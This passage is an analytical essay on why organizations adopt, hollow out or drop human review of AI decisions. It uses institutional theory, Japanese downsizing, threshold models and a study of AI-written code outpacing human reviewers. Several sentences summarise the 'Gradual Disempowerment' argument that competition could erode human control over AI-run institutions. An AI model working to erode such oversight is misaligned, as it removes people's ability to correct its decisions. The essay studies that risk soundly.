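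Hallett's school is a warning for inspectors of human review. Reviewers may have approved nearly everything for years because their managers wanted speed, and may reasonably feel betrayed when an inspector calls it negligence. They will also adapt to whatever the inspector measures. If a bank learns that its supervisor is suspicious of low override rates, its officers can overturn more recommendations. Unless they also get better information and more time, they may resemble the random reviewer, whose override rate looks acceptable but whose overrides leave customers worse off.

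## How human review is dropped

Some organizations may go beyond ritual review and remove the reviewer altogether. If outsiders expect a person to check AI decisions, managers have to weigh the wages saved by dropping review against the risk to the organization's legitimacy. Nobody seems to have tracked the abandonment of human review across a whole field, so the closest evidence comes from other practices that organizations once treated as normal and then gave up.

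### Why established practices end

Christine Oliver, a management scholar, set out the main reasons organizations abandon established practices in *The Antecedents of Deinstitutionalization* (1992). Political pressure builds when the people who defend a practice lose influence, or when poor results strengthen its critics. Functional pressure builds when the practice no longer seems worthwhile. Social pressure builds when people stop sharing the beliefs behind it, perhaps because the staff or the law has changed. Oliver added that practices decay unless people keep renewing them, which she called entropy, and that inertia slows any change.

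A bank whose loan officers approve an AI system's recommendations could drop that review for several reasons. A data scientist might replace a retiring head of lending who believed in credit committees. The model might improve until the officers correct very few mistakes. New officers who have never assessed a loan without the model might see the approval step as a leftover from earlier practice. Or the bank might not replace officers who leave, and pass their cases to colleagues until each approval takes seconds. Inertia could instead keep the review in place if the approval screen is built so deep into the lending software that nobody wants to pay to remove it.

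Oliver also distinguished the open rejection of a practice from its gradual dissipation. A bank that announces fully automated lending has openly rejected human review, and its supervisor, customers and staff can all object. Review can also dissipate without any announcement if the bank lets its officers' caseload triple while its policy still requires a person to decide.

One objection to functional causes is that people who take a practice for granted never compare it with alternatives, so dissatisfaction can't be what ends it. On this view, if managers openly weigh whether a practice is worth keeping, it was common but never institutionalized. That may well be true of the approval prompts of AI coding agents, which many programmers chose to switch off, but it fits credit committees less well, since they are much older than AI.

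### Permanent employment in Japan

Large Japanese firms used to hire employees straight from school or university and keep them until they retired in their fifties. After the stock market fell and the boom ended in 1991, many managers concluded that they had too many staff. But a firm that cut jobs risked its reputation with customers, recruits and the press. One government official told researchers that people would see such a firm as a "bad company".

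Ahmadjian and Robinson (2001), in *Downsizing and the Deinstitutionalization of Permanent Employment in Japan*, followed 1,638 listed firms in 18 industries from 1990 to 1997. They counted a firm as downsizing in any year when its workforce fell by 5% or more. The share of firms downsizing rose from 5.9% in 1990 to 24% in 1997, and by then more than half had downsized at least once.

Firms with low returns on assets or weak sales growth were more likely to downsize. Among firms with similar results, older firms, those that paid high wages and those that graduates ranked among the most attractive employers were more reluctant to cut jobs. Large firms were also more reluctant while job cuts were still rare. Firms with more foreign shareholders, who cared less about the Japanese system, were quicker to cut jobs.

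The more firms had downsized over the previous three years, the less a firm's size, age, reputation or wages restrained it from doing the same. Ahmadjian and Robinson call this "safety in numbers" because critics are less likely to single out any one firm when many do something that people disapprove of. In 1993 the electronics company Pioneer gave 35 senior employees a choice between retirement and dismissal. The press treated this as a sign that permanent employment was ending, and Pioneer withdrew the plan within weeks. A few years later, similar announcements by other firms attracted little attention.

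Downsizing remained closely tied to poor profits and sales, whereas healthy firms should have started cutting too if job cuts had simply become respectable. The effect of other firms' cuts also remained after Ahmadjian and Robinson allowed for how many years of losses each firm had suffered, so the pattern doesn't just reflect large firms' ability to wait longer. A worsening economy doesn't explain it either, because growth picked up after 1994, just as downsizing was spreading. Ahmadjian and Robinson concede that they can't rule out everything else that changed over those years.

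The evidence is weaker for workforce cuts of 10% or more, where only the restraining effect of a good reputation clearly faded as other firms cut. Ahmadjian and Robinson think such large cuts were still rare enough to stand out. Their measure also includes hiring freezes and transfers to affiliated companies, so a firm could "downsize" without dismissing anyone.

Scholars disagree about how far Japanese firms abandoned permanent employment. Ahmadjian and Robinson predicted that firms would not return to the system of the 1980s. *Race to the Bottom?*, an article on Japanese multinationals, argues that lifetime employment is still intact, and notes that even in the 1980s it covered only about a third of workers. Both could be right, because a firm can shrink through early retirement and reduced hiring while keeping its promise to most of its core staff. If banks stopped having people review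 small loans but kept their credit committees for large ones, observers would probably disagree in the same way about whether the human-authority norm had survived.

### Radio stations that changed their format

Firms can also abandon a practice together when nobody would blame them for it. In *Jumping Ship*, Greve (1995) studied radio stations that gave up a programming strategy, which was the Easy Listening format between 1984 and 1993, according to a summary by Business Psychology, a website about research on work. Managers could not know how well the format or its alternatives would do, so they looked at what other stations did. The stations they could easily observe influenced them most, and corporate links between stations were an important way that abandonment spread from one market to another.

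Other firms' job cuts shielded Japanese firms from blame for their own, while other stations' decisions gave radio stations information about what might work. Predictions about AI depend on which of these applies. If a bank keeps loan officers reviewing AI decisions for fear of blame, it will want to see many other banks remove theirs first, and the most respected banks will probably move last. If it keeps them because it doesn't know what they contribute, one sister bank that automated its lending and did well might be enough to persuade it. A respected bank could then move early and lead others to follow.

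Neither effect is universal. Ahmadjian and Robinson discuss a 1996 study by Kraatz and Zajac of American liberal arts colleges, many of which added professional programs that went against their traditions. The study found little evidence that social constraints slowed the colleges or that the number of other colleges making the change influenced them. One possible reason is that a college could add a business degree and keep teaching the liberal arts, whereas job cuts directly broke the promise of permanent employment.

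### Where the comparison with AI fails

Doing what other firms do makes a firm safer only if people can see that the others are doing it. Japan's leading business newspaper carried 505 announcements of restructuring in 1990 and 5,324 in 1994, and anyone with a radio can hear that a station has changed its format. But hardly anyone outside a bank can tell whether its officers still read refused applications. A bank can therefore drop review without waiting for others to do so first. However, a cautious bank can't justify dropping review by pointing to its rivals, unless it believes surveys like those discussed earlier.

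The people human review protects are also poorly placed to defend it. A loan applicant usually doesn't know whether anyone looked at the file, whereas Japanese employees knew what their employers had promised, and a union helped make Pioneer back down. A profession can defend review on other people's behalf, as doctors did when they helped write California's law on insurance decisions, but loan reviewers don't belong to a licensed profession.

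The law may make human review more durable than permanent employment, which was largely an implicit contract. Employers risked less by breaking that contract as more of them did so. A statute that requires a physician to decide whether care is medically necessary stays in force even if other insurers ignore it. But a regulator with a small staff may struggle to pursue many offenders at once, so the legal risk to each could still fall.

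There is also no clear moment when a company abandons human review, because it can review fewer decisions each month or spend less time on each. A radio station, by contrast, either broadcasts Easy Listening or doesn't. A company may cut back on review when business is good, because it produces more than its reviewers can check, whereas Japanese firms mostly cut jobs when business was bad.

### Competition against conformity

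*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden AI takeover. On this account, economies and governments have a reason to serve human interests because they have always needed human labor and judgment. That reason weakens if AI does most of the work better. As each firm or agency hands a little more authority to AI, the loss of human influence becomes hard to reverse.

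As AI gets better and faster at choosing investments and managing supplies, competition pushes firms to delegate those decisions to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps large enough to make them uncompetitive. Firms that delegate would eventually replace those that resist.

They add that expecting automation can speed this up. If a bank expects to automate credit analysis, it has less reason to train junior analysts now. Ten years later it may have nobody who can judge whether the model is wrong, so it could not restore real review even if a regulator demanded it. Firms that profit from automation can also use their wealth to influence the law, so the legal penalty for dropping review may not last.

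This argument about competitive selection fits the theory of institutional isomorphism. In Powell's summary, pressure to conform matters most where competitive selection is weak. If human review makes a firm worse at what its market rewards, a professional norm is unlikely to keep the review in place when competition is fierce.

We would then expect software companies to drop review early, licensed banks later and government agencies last. The change in coding agents' defaults during 2026 is consistent with that order, but it is weak evidence. Software is also easier to test than a loan decision, so review would be less necessary there even without competition.

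*Gradual Disempowerment* is a theoretical paper and offers no data on firms that lost business because they kept their reviewers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans are gradually disempowered. If AI stayed unreliable at some tasks, firms that kept reviewers for those tasks might instead win customers.

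Competition has already affected a different safeguard. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its own models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Kulveit and colleagues would expect a company to make a safeguard depend on the position of its rivals. However, pausing development is different from having a person check decisions, and Anthropic changed its commitment in a public document, where critics could see it.

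### A company that doubled its output

The competition argument implies that human review becomes more of a burden as AI increases output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence on this from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

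The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90% of them, according to the company's own labels. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
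|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Much of the extra human review also consisted of approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

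This looks like dissipation in Oliver's sense. The executive did not mention review in the target, and the company could do less human review without rejecting it. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Meanwhile, its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. A company can buy more AI more easily than it can find more people who know the code well enough to review it.

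The reviewers did not get much faster either. Pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from the first human review to merging, although they needed no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests get no review.

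He and colleagues found no clear evidence that the missing reviews did harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers did not seem to have to fix AI-written changes unusually often. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code would be to maintain. AI review may have caught the problems that human reviewers used to catch, or the human reviewers may never have caught much.

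The study covers one company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit developers' spending on it. It supports the claim that review becomes a bottleneck when writing code becomes easier, but it provides no evidence that the company would have lost customers by requiring human review of every change.

### What errors cost

More AI output does not by itself make human review a worse investment. Suppose a bank's officers cost $60 an hour and spend ten minutes reviewing each of 10,000 loan recommendations, for a total of $100,000. If 300 recommendations are wrong and the officers catch 180 of them, the bank pays about $556 for each corrected mistake. With twice as many recommendations, the bank pays twice as much and corrects twice as many mistakes, so the cost per corrected mistake stays the same.

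A better model raises the cost of each corrected mistake. If only 100 recommendations are wrong and the officers catch 60, each correction costs about $1,667. These invented figures leave out good recommendations that officers wrongly overturn, which would make review look worse. As AI improves, a firm that compares costs this way has a growing reason to drop the reviewer, unless the remaining mistakes are the expensive ones.

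Who bears the loss from a mistake also matters. If the model approves a $20,000 loan to someone who can't repay it, the bank loses money, so spending $1,667 to catch the mistake may be worthwhile. If the model wrongly refuses a good applicant, the bank loses some interest and the applicant may lose a house. Competition gives the bank much less reason to catch the second mistake than the first, but liability can make human review worth its cost if the applicant can sue or a regulator can fine the bank.

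This suggests a narrower version of the competition argument, in which competition removes review where it catches little or where errors harm people outside the firm, but preserves it where errors harm the firm itself. Rare disasters are an exception, because a firm without reviewers may undercut its rivals for years before a disaster happens, and by then the more careful firms may have gone out of business or dropped review too.

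### A model of ten firms

The interaction of blame, legal penalties and savings can be hard to follow without a model. The sociologist Granovetter developed a simple kind of model for such problems in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using riots as an example. A person's threshold is the proportion of the group they would have to see join the riot before joining it themselves. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. Instigators have a threshold of zero, and people with more to lose have higher thresholds.

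Imagine ten firms that all have human review. Dropping it would save one firm 1, another 2, and so on up to 10. The units and all the numbers are illustrative. A firm drops review when its saving is at least

*F* + *L*(1 − *x*)

where *x* is the share of the ten firms that has already dropped it. *L* is the blame that falls on a firm that drops review before anyone else, and it fades as others follow. *F* is a legal penalty that stays the same however many firms break the rule.

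Suppose there is no legal penalty and blame starts at 10. The firm that would save 10 drops review. Blame for the next firm falls to 9, so the firm that would save 9 follows, and this continues until all ten have dropped review. Now suppose blame starts at 7 and the legal penalty is 3. The total is still 10, so the firm that would save 10 still drops review. But the total for the next firm is 9.3, more than the 9 it would save, so no other firm follows.

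| Firms that have dropped review | Largest saving among the rest | Penalty if *L* = 10, *F* = 0 | Penalty if *L* = 7, *F* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |

The two industries look the same until the first firm drops human review. Before then, managers surveyed in either industry would report the same expected savings and the same fear of going first.

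The example is finely balanced, because in the first industry each saving exactly matches the penalty. It is less so if the penalty starts lower. If blame starts at 8 and there is no legal penalty, all ten firms still drop review. If blame starts at 5 and the legal penalty is 3, five firms do. A penalty that doesn't fade still makes a large difference, but it now stops the process after five firms instead of one.

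Small differences between firms can matter just as much. In Granovetter's best-known example, a crowd of 100 people includes one who will riot alone, one who will join a single rioter, one who will join two, and so on. Everybody ends up rioting. If the person who would join a single rioter instead needs to see two, the riot stops at one. The same thing happens among the ten firms when there is no legal penalty and blame starts at 10. If the firm that would save 9 saves only 8, it keeps its reviewers, and so do all the firms that would have followed it. An industry may therefore keep its reviewers without having a strong norm.

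The savings in the model are net of the cost of extra errors. If errors cost every firm 3, the largest saving falls from 10 to 7, and with a starting penalty of 10, no firm in either industry drops review. If errors cost 3 only for the two firms that had the least to gain, those two would lose money by dropping review, but the other eight in the industry without a legal penalty would still drop it.

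The model can also represent the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Suppose that firms without reviewers cut their prices, so that each firm that drops review raises by 0.5 the amount every other firm would save by doing the same. In the industry where the legal penalty is 3 and blame starts at 7, the second firm would then save 9.5 and face a penalty of 9.3, so it follows the first. Eventually all ten firms drop review, whereas without price competition the process stopped after one firm at the same legal penalty. With a legal penalty of 6 and blame starting at 4, the process again stops after one firm, because the second would save 9.5 and face a penalty of 9.6.

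### Ritual review in the model

Firms can also choose ritual review, in which they keep a reviewer who does very little. Suppose that this costs 1 plus the expected penalty for being caught, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 10 and a one-in-ten chance give an expected penalty of 1. Full review costs each firm the amount it would save by dropping review.

If the expected penalty is 1, ritual review costs 2 in total, so the eight firms for which full review costs 3 or more prefer the ritual. If the expected penalty is 6, ritual review costs 7, and only the three firms for which full review costs 8, 9 or 10 prefer it. Regulators could raise the expected penalty with larger fines or better detection, for instance by planting errors.

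Ritual review also prevents open abandonment in this example. At the start, the firm with the most to save would face a penalty of 10 if it dropped review, but ritual review would cost it only 2 or 7. It chooses ritual review, so no firm becomes the first to drop review openly, and the blame for doing so never begins to fade. An industry could therefore keep its reviewers indefinitely while most of them do very little, and to outsiders every firm would appear to respect the norm.

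Stricter enforcement can then backfire if it covers only ritual review. Suppose a regulator raises the expected penalty for ritual review to 10 but sets no penalty for having no reviewer. Ritual review now costs 11. If the blame for having no reviewer starts at 10, the firm with the most to save drops review openly, and the other nine follow one by one. A rule against ritual review would work better together with a penalty for having no review. New York City's hiring law has a related problem because it rewards employers for having a nominal reviewer.

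The model omits a great deal:

- **Visibility.** Each firm knows how many others have dropped review. Real firms mostly have to guess.
- **Status.** Every firm counts equally, but a famous bank that drops review would probably provide more cover than an obscure one.
- **Scandals.** Blame only fades. A public failure could bring it back suddenly, even for firms that dropped review years earlier.
- **Partial review.** Firms can't check a sample of decisions, review only the large ones or move from approval to monitoring.
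- **Going back.** The model ignores the cost of hiring and training reviewers again, which could keep firms from restoring review after they regret dropping it.
- **Changes in the law.** The legal penalty is fixed, although firms can lobby against it and legislators can postpone it, as the EU did with the duties in the AI Act.
- **Belief.** Managers only count costs. Some may keep reviewers because they think that a person should answer for a decision that changes someone's life, whatever other firms do.

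## Telling the pressures apart

A researcher studying firms usually sees only the outcome, such as five insurers that all have a doctor review the refusals their software recommends. One may do so because its state requires it, another because its medical director insists, and a third because a larger rival does. The fourth may have bought software that won't issue a refusal without a doctor's name, and the fifth may have found that doctors catch expensive mistakes. All five would report the same practice in a survey. But if the state repealed its law, the first might drop the review while the others kept it.

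The main weakness of institutional isomorphism as an explanation is that several other theories also predict that organizations will grow alike. DiMaggio and Powell also warned in 1983 that their three pressures would not always be distinct in practice.

### Why researchers favored imitation

Mizruchi and Fein (1999), in *The social construction of organizational knowledge*, reviewed journal articles that cited the 1983 paper to see which of its ideas each one used. Of the 26 articles that tried to measure the pressures, only two measured all three. Researchers, especially leading ones in the field, gave imitation far more attention than its place in the original paper would justify.

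Mizruchi and Fein argued that scholars read a classic selectively, guided by what interests their colleagues. North American organization theorists were then more interested in how managers make choices than in how powerful organizations force them to act, and imitation suited that interest.

Evidence that looks like imitation is also easy to find. A researcher can count how many similar firms have already adopted a practice and test whether the count predicts who adopts next. If eight of ten banks appoint an AI reviewer and the last two follow, the count predicts adoption well. It would predict adoption equally well if the banks' supervisor had asked all ten to appoint a reviewer and two were slow to comply. A study that measures only one pressure can easily attribute the effects of the others to it.

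### How strong the pressures are

The working paper *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007) is a meta-analysis that pooled 234 correlations from 51 studies. Of these, 184 measured the link between one of the pressures and similarity among organizations, and nearly half of those concerned imitation.

| Pressure | Number of correlations | Average correlation with similarity | Range expected to cover 80% of true correlations |
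|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | 56 | 0.07 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| Mimetic | 89 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Normative | 39 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.28 |

These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.10 means that one measure accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. The averages are also too close together to rank the pressures. Imitation had the most consistent effect, but perhaps only because a few huge data sets dominate its average. Its results cover 6.4 million observations, while those for each of the other pressures cover fewer than 100,000.

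The results vary more within each pressure. Professional credentials had a correlation of 0.31 with similarity in organizations' policies, compared with 0.08 for professional networks, though the credentials figure comes from only seven correlations. Copying what many others did had a correlation of 0.08, while copying what had worked for others had almost none. If AI oversight followed the same pattern, the degrees and certificates of a bank's risk staff would predict its review procedures better than its rivals' results would.

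Studies that looked at organizations at a single point in time also found correlations about 0.11 higher than studies that followed them over time, a difference larger than any of the averages in the table. Heugens and Lander suggest that organizations may converge during some periods and diverge in others. Another possibility is that studies of a single point in time exaggerate the effect of the pressures because they can't show whether the pressure or the practice came first. The pooled figures are also simple correlations, so they don't separate causes that occur together. For example, where a law requires human review, employers probably hire more compliance staff too, so the correlation for either one would partly reflect the other.

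The published article, *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)* (Heugens and Lander, 2009), concluded that social structure has a weak influence on organizations. It also found that organizations that adopted the expected forms did better both symbolically, for example in reputation, and in substance. The working paper had found only mixed support for the gains in substance.

The studies in the working paper date from 2006 or earlier, and none examined human review of AI. The effect could also be strong for a few kinds of practice even if the average across many is weak. Still, these results make isomorphism a poor default explanation for why two banks review AI decisions in the same way.

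### Civil service reform in American cities

In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker found a better way to separate the causes. In the late nineteenth century, many American city governments gave jobs to the ruling party's supporters. Civil service reform replaced this practice with competitive exams and protection against political dismissal. Tolbert and Zucker traced its adoption by cities from 1880 to 1935. Some states required their cities to adopt the reform, while others let them choose.

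Civil service reform spread much faster where the state required it. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and cities' reasons for adopting it seemed to change. Before 1915, characteristics such as a city's size and its share of immigrants helped predict whether it would adopt. Tolbert and Zucker took these characteristics as signs of the problems and political conflicts that reform was meant to settle. The same characteristics predicted very little among later adopters, and they concluded that by then cities were adopting civil service rules because people had come to expect them of a properly run city.

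This is a good test because it compares the same reform with and without a legal requirement, and early adopters with late ones. Its weakness is that Tolbert and Zucker inferred legitimacy from the failure of other predictors instead of measuring it. The cities with the greatest need may have adopted reform first, leaving a more uniform group in which the effect of need was harder to detect. Reform may also have become cheaper once cities could copy existing rules and exams.

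Eleven years later, Tolbert and Zucker (1994) argued in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations* for a narrower use of the theory. Resource dependence, they said, already accounts for similarity among organizations in similar environments, so institutional theory adds little there and becomes useful when organizations in very different environments adopt the same structure. By this standard, the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops are a poor test because one supervisor oversees them all. A hospital, a bank and a games studio with the same approval rule for AI would be a better test.

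Tolbert and Zucker also argued that it is efficient for an organization to watch how a structure works in similar organizations before deciding whether to adopt it. For example, a bank might wait to see whether reviewers at rival banks catch errors before it adopts reviews itself. In the data, this bank would look the same as one that copies its rivals to appear respectable.

They also saw a contradiction in Meyer and Rowan's account. If people take a structure for granted as necessary and effective, it should affect what they do, yet Meyer and Rowan described structures with little connection to daily work. If loan officers sign without reading and everyone in the bank knows it, their review may be useful for show without being an institution in the full sense. Researchers therefore have to ask both whether an organization has human review and what its staff believe about it.

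### The same test for AI oversight

If human review of AI followed the pattern of civil service reform, the first firms to adopt it without a legal requirement would be those with the most to gain, because they had error-prone models, expensive complaints or many decisions that could seriously harm someone. Years later, firms would adopt it whether or not their models made many mistakes. Where a law required review, firms would adopt it around the date the law took effect, largely regardless of their error rates.

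The same pattern could also appear as firms drop human review. The first to drop it might be those with the most accurate models, with others following regardless of how accurate theirs were. Evidence of that would suggest that imitation was weakening the human-authority norm.

Dating the adoption of human review is harder than dating a city's civil service law. A bank with an old credit committee can acquire "human oversight of AI" by adding a model and leaving the committee unchanged. Researchers would need a clearer event, such as the first written rule that lets a reviewer reject the model's recommendation. They would also need to record separately when the firm gave reviewers enough time to use that power, which may be years after it adopted the rule.

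### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what we'd expect to see if one cause were mainly responsible for the spread of human review.

| Main cause | Who adopts first | What triggers adoption | How alike the wording is | How deep the practice goes | What happens when the pressure is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Firms that the rule covers | A starting date or an inspection | Close to the statute, so it differs between jurisdictions | As deep as the regulator can check | Firms that never wanted review cut it back |
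| Professions | Firms with many licensed or certified staff | New guidance, training or hires | Shared professional terms, even across borders | Deep where members have authority and risk discipline | Review continues while the same staff remain in charge |
| Imitation | Firms that watch or resemble earlier adopters | News that an admired firm has adopted it | Similar labels, different details | Often shallow, because outsiders see little more than the label | Firms drop review after the firms they admire do |
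| Shared supplier | Customers of the same product | A purchase or software update | Nearly identical among customers | As deep as the software enforces | Practice changes with the next default, except where customers override it |
| It works | Firms with the most costly errors | A serious mistake or a successful trial | Varies with the task | Deepest where mistakes cost the firm most | Review continues until better models make it poor value |

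Wording is the easiest of these to compare, but it can mislead, as with the phrases that American agencies took from OMB's definitions and form. Depth is more informative, though researchers can measure it only if the organization cooperates. The last column is probably the clearest test, because the five explanations differ most once the pressure has gone.

Causes also overlap. Doctors sponsored California's law on medical necessity, so crediting its whole effect to the state would overlook their role.

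### An adoption-rate model

Researchers can compare the causes by estimating how much each one changes a firm's chance of adopting human review. A simple version is

*p* = *a* + *mM* + *sS* + *qx* + *bB*

where *p* is the chance that a firm without human review adopts it this year. *M* is 1 if a law requires review and 0 if not. *S* is the share of relevant staff with professional credentials, *x* is the share of the firm's peers that had adopted review by last year, and *B* is the benefit the firm expects, on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers *m*, *s*, *q* and *b* measure the strength of each influence, and *a* covers everything else. A supplier's default could have its own term.

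In an invented example, *a* is 0.02, *m* is 0.4, *s* is 0.1, *q* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2. A fifth of each firm's relevant staff have credentials.

| Situation | Chance of adoption if the firm expects no benefit | Chance if it expects the most benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate, 10% of peers have adopted | 7% | 27% |
| No mandate, 70% of peers have adopted | 25% | 45% |
| Mandate, 10% of peers have adopted | 47% | 67% |

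The firm with the most to gain is nearly four times as likely to adopt as the firm with nothing to gain when few peers have adopted, but less than twice as likely once 70% have. Managers in this example give the expected benefit the same weight throughout, so a weaker link between need and adoption among late adopters doesn't prove that they stopped caring about results. To test that, researchers would estimate *b* separately for early and late years and see whether it fell.

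Their late estimate would also rest on few of the firms with the most to gain from review, and those firms might be unusual in some way that nobody had measured. If the early adoption rates lasted five years, only about 21 of every 100 such firms would still lack review, compared with 70 of every 100 firms with nothing to gain.

The expected benefit, *B*, is the hardest term to measure, partly because a firm's expectations may rise when its peers report good results. If researchers measure *B* badly, the estimated effect of *q* will include some of the effect of *B*, and learning from peers will look like conformity.

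### Why peers' influence is hard to measure

Even good measurements may not reveal whether firms copied one another. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together, but knows nothing about mirrors, can't tell whether the image causes the movements or reflects them. Similarly, a firm's behavior is part of its group's behavior, so seeing the two change together doesn't show which affects the other.

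Manski distinguished three reasons why members of a group may act alike. They may respond to what the others do. They may respond to what the others are like, as when a small bank among large ones has customers who expect a large bank's procedures. Or they may already be similar or face the same circumstances, such as a new regulation or an alarming news story. One firm's adoption leads directly to another's only in the first case.

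A little algebra shows the difficulty. Let *D* be the direct effect of a news story on the share of firms with human review, and let each firm raise its own chance of having review by *r* points for every point by which the group's share rises. The total rise *Y* is then *D* + *rY*, which works out as

*Y* = *D* / (1 − *r*)

Suppose the share of firms with human review rises by 30 points after the story. If no firm copies another, *r* is 0 and the story had a direct effect of 30 points. If *r* is 0.5, the direct effect was 15 points and imitation doubled it. Both accounts fit the total, and data on more firms in the same group wouldn't show which is right.

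The adoption-rate model uses peers' behavior from the year before, which helps identify imitation only if shared causes don't persist. If a supervisor inspected the largest banks one year and the smaller ones the next, the smaller banks would look like imitators.

An event that affects some firms directly and others only through those firms can help tell the pressures apart. For example, a local insurer might operate in a state with no law on AI, while its main rivals also operate in California. If the rivals introduce clinician review everywhere because of California's law, and the local insurer then does the same, imitation becomes a more plausible explanation. But the insurer may also have added review because it expects its own state to pass a similar law, or because it uses the same software as its rivals.

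### Little direct research

In *New institutional theory and AI* (2024), Rudko, Bashirpour Bonab and colleagues described the literature applying this theory to AI as "almost non-existent" and proposed research questions and ways to study them. More theoretical work has appeared since, including the 2026 papers on AI substitution and on documents people produce with AI, but neither paper followed real organizations to see which pressure changed them.

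*Institutional Theory (IT) and Diffusion of Innovation (DOI)* addresses a question similar to Tolbert and Zucker's, namely whether early adopters of AI resist coercive pressure more than others and whether latecomers follow norms more closely. However, it is a theoretical essay with no new data, and it concerns the adoption of AI, not of human oversight, which a firm can adopt early even if it adopts AI late, or the reverse.

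McGee's nine interviews remain among the most direct evidence on human oversight, but they can't distinguish the effect of regulation from that of usefulness. No study seems to have tracked human review across many organizations and tested law, professions, imitation, suppliers and usefulness as competing explanations for it.

### Events that could provide evidence

Researchers can't assign AI laws to firms at random, but the staggered start dates of the state laws on medical necessity come reasonably close to an experiment. These laws took effect between January 2025 and July 2026, so a national insurer may have had to follow a rule in one state months before a similar rule took effect in another. Suppose its reviewers' average time per refusal rises from three minutes to six in a state with a new law, and from three to five in a state without one. The law's apparent effect is one extra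 minute, because the other two minutes of the increase would probably have happened without it. But if the insurer changed its procedure in every state because of the law, this comparison would understate the law's effect.

Researchers could use the postponement of the EU duties to make two comparisons. They could compare firms' oversight budgets before and after the delay, if the firms kept records. They could also compare credit-scoring and hiring software, which the duties will cover from December 2027, with AI in products such as medical devices, which they will cover from August 2028. Medical devices already face safety rules, so the two groups aren't equivalent, but a sudden change in only the first group in early 2028 would suggest that the law caused it. Researchers would need to start measuring before then, and firms that prepared early would make the law's effect harder to detect.

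Federal waivers in the United States could show what happens when a requirement is removed, but agencies have used few of them. The uses of AI that lost their high-impact label may be more informative. If officials keep reviewing the output of those systems as carefully as before, something other than the requirement probably sustained the review. But agencies choose which uses to waive or relabel, and they may choose those where review was already weak or unnecessary.

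A change in a product can serve the same purpose. Claude Code's auto mode became the default for smaller customers before it did for large enterprises. If manual approval fell suddenly when each group's default changed, that would suggest the default was responsible, particularly if users of other coding agents kept approving actions at the same rate. The two groups differ in customer size and in how closely administrators control the software, so researchers should compare each group with its own earlier behavior.

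All of these comparisons require data on the same organizations over time, which VentureBeat's monthly surveys of different respondents can't provide. Researchers would need to know how many cases each reviewer handles, whether they can refuse a recommendation, and how many planted errors they catch. Organizations with ritual review would be less likely to take part, so a study that relied on volunteers would probably overestimate the quality of human oversight.
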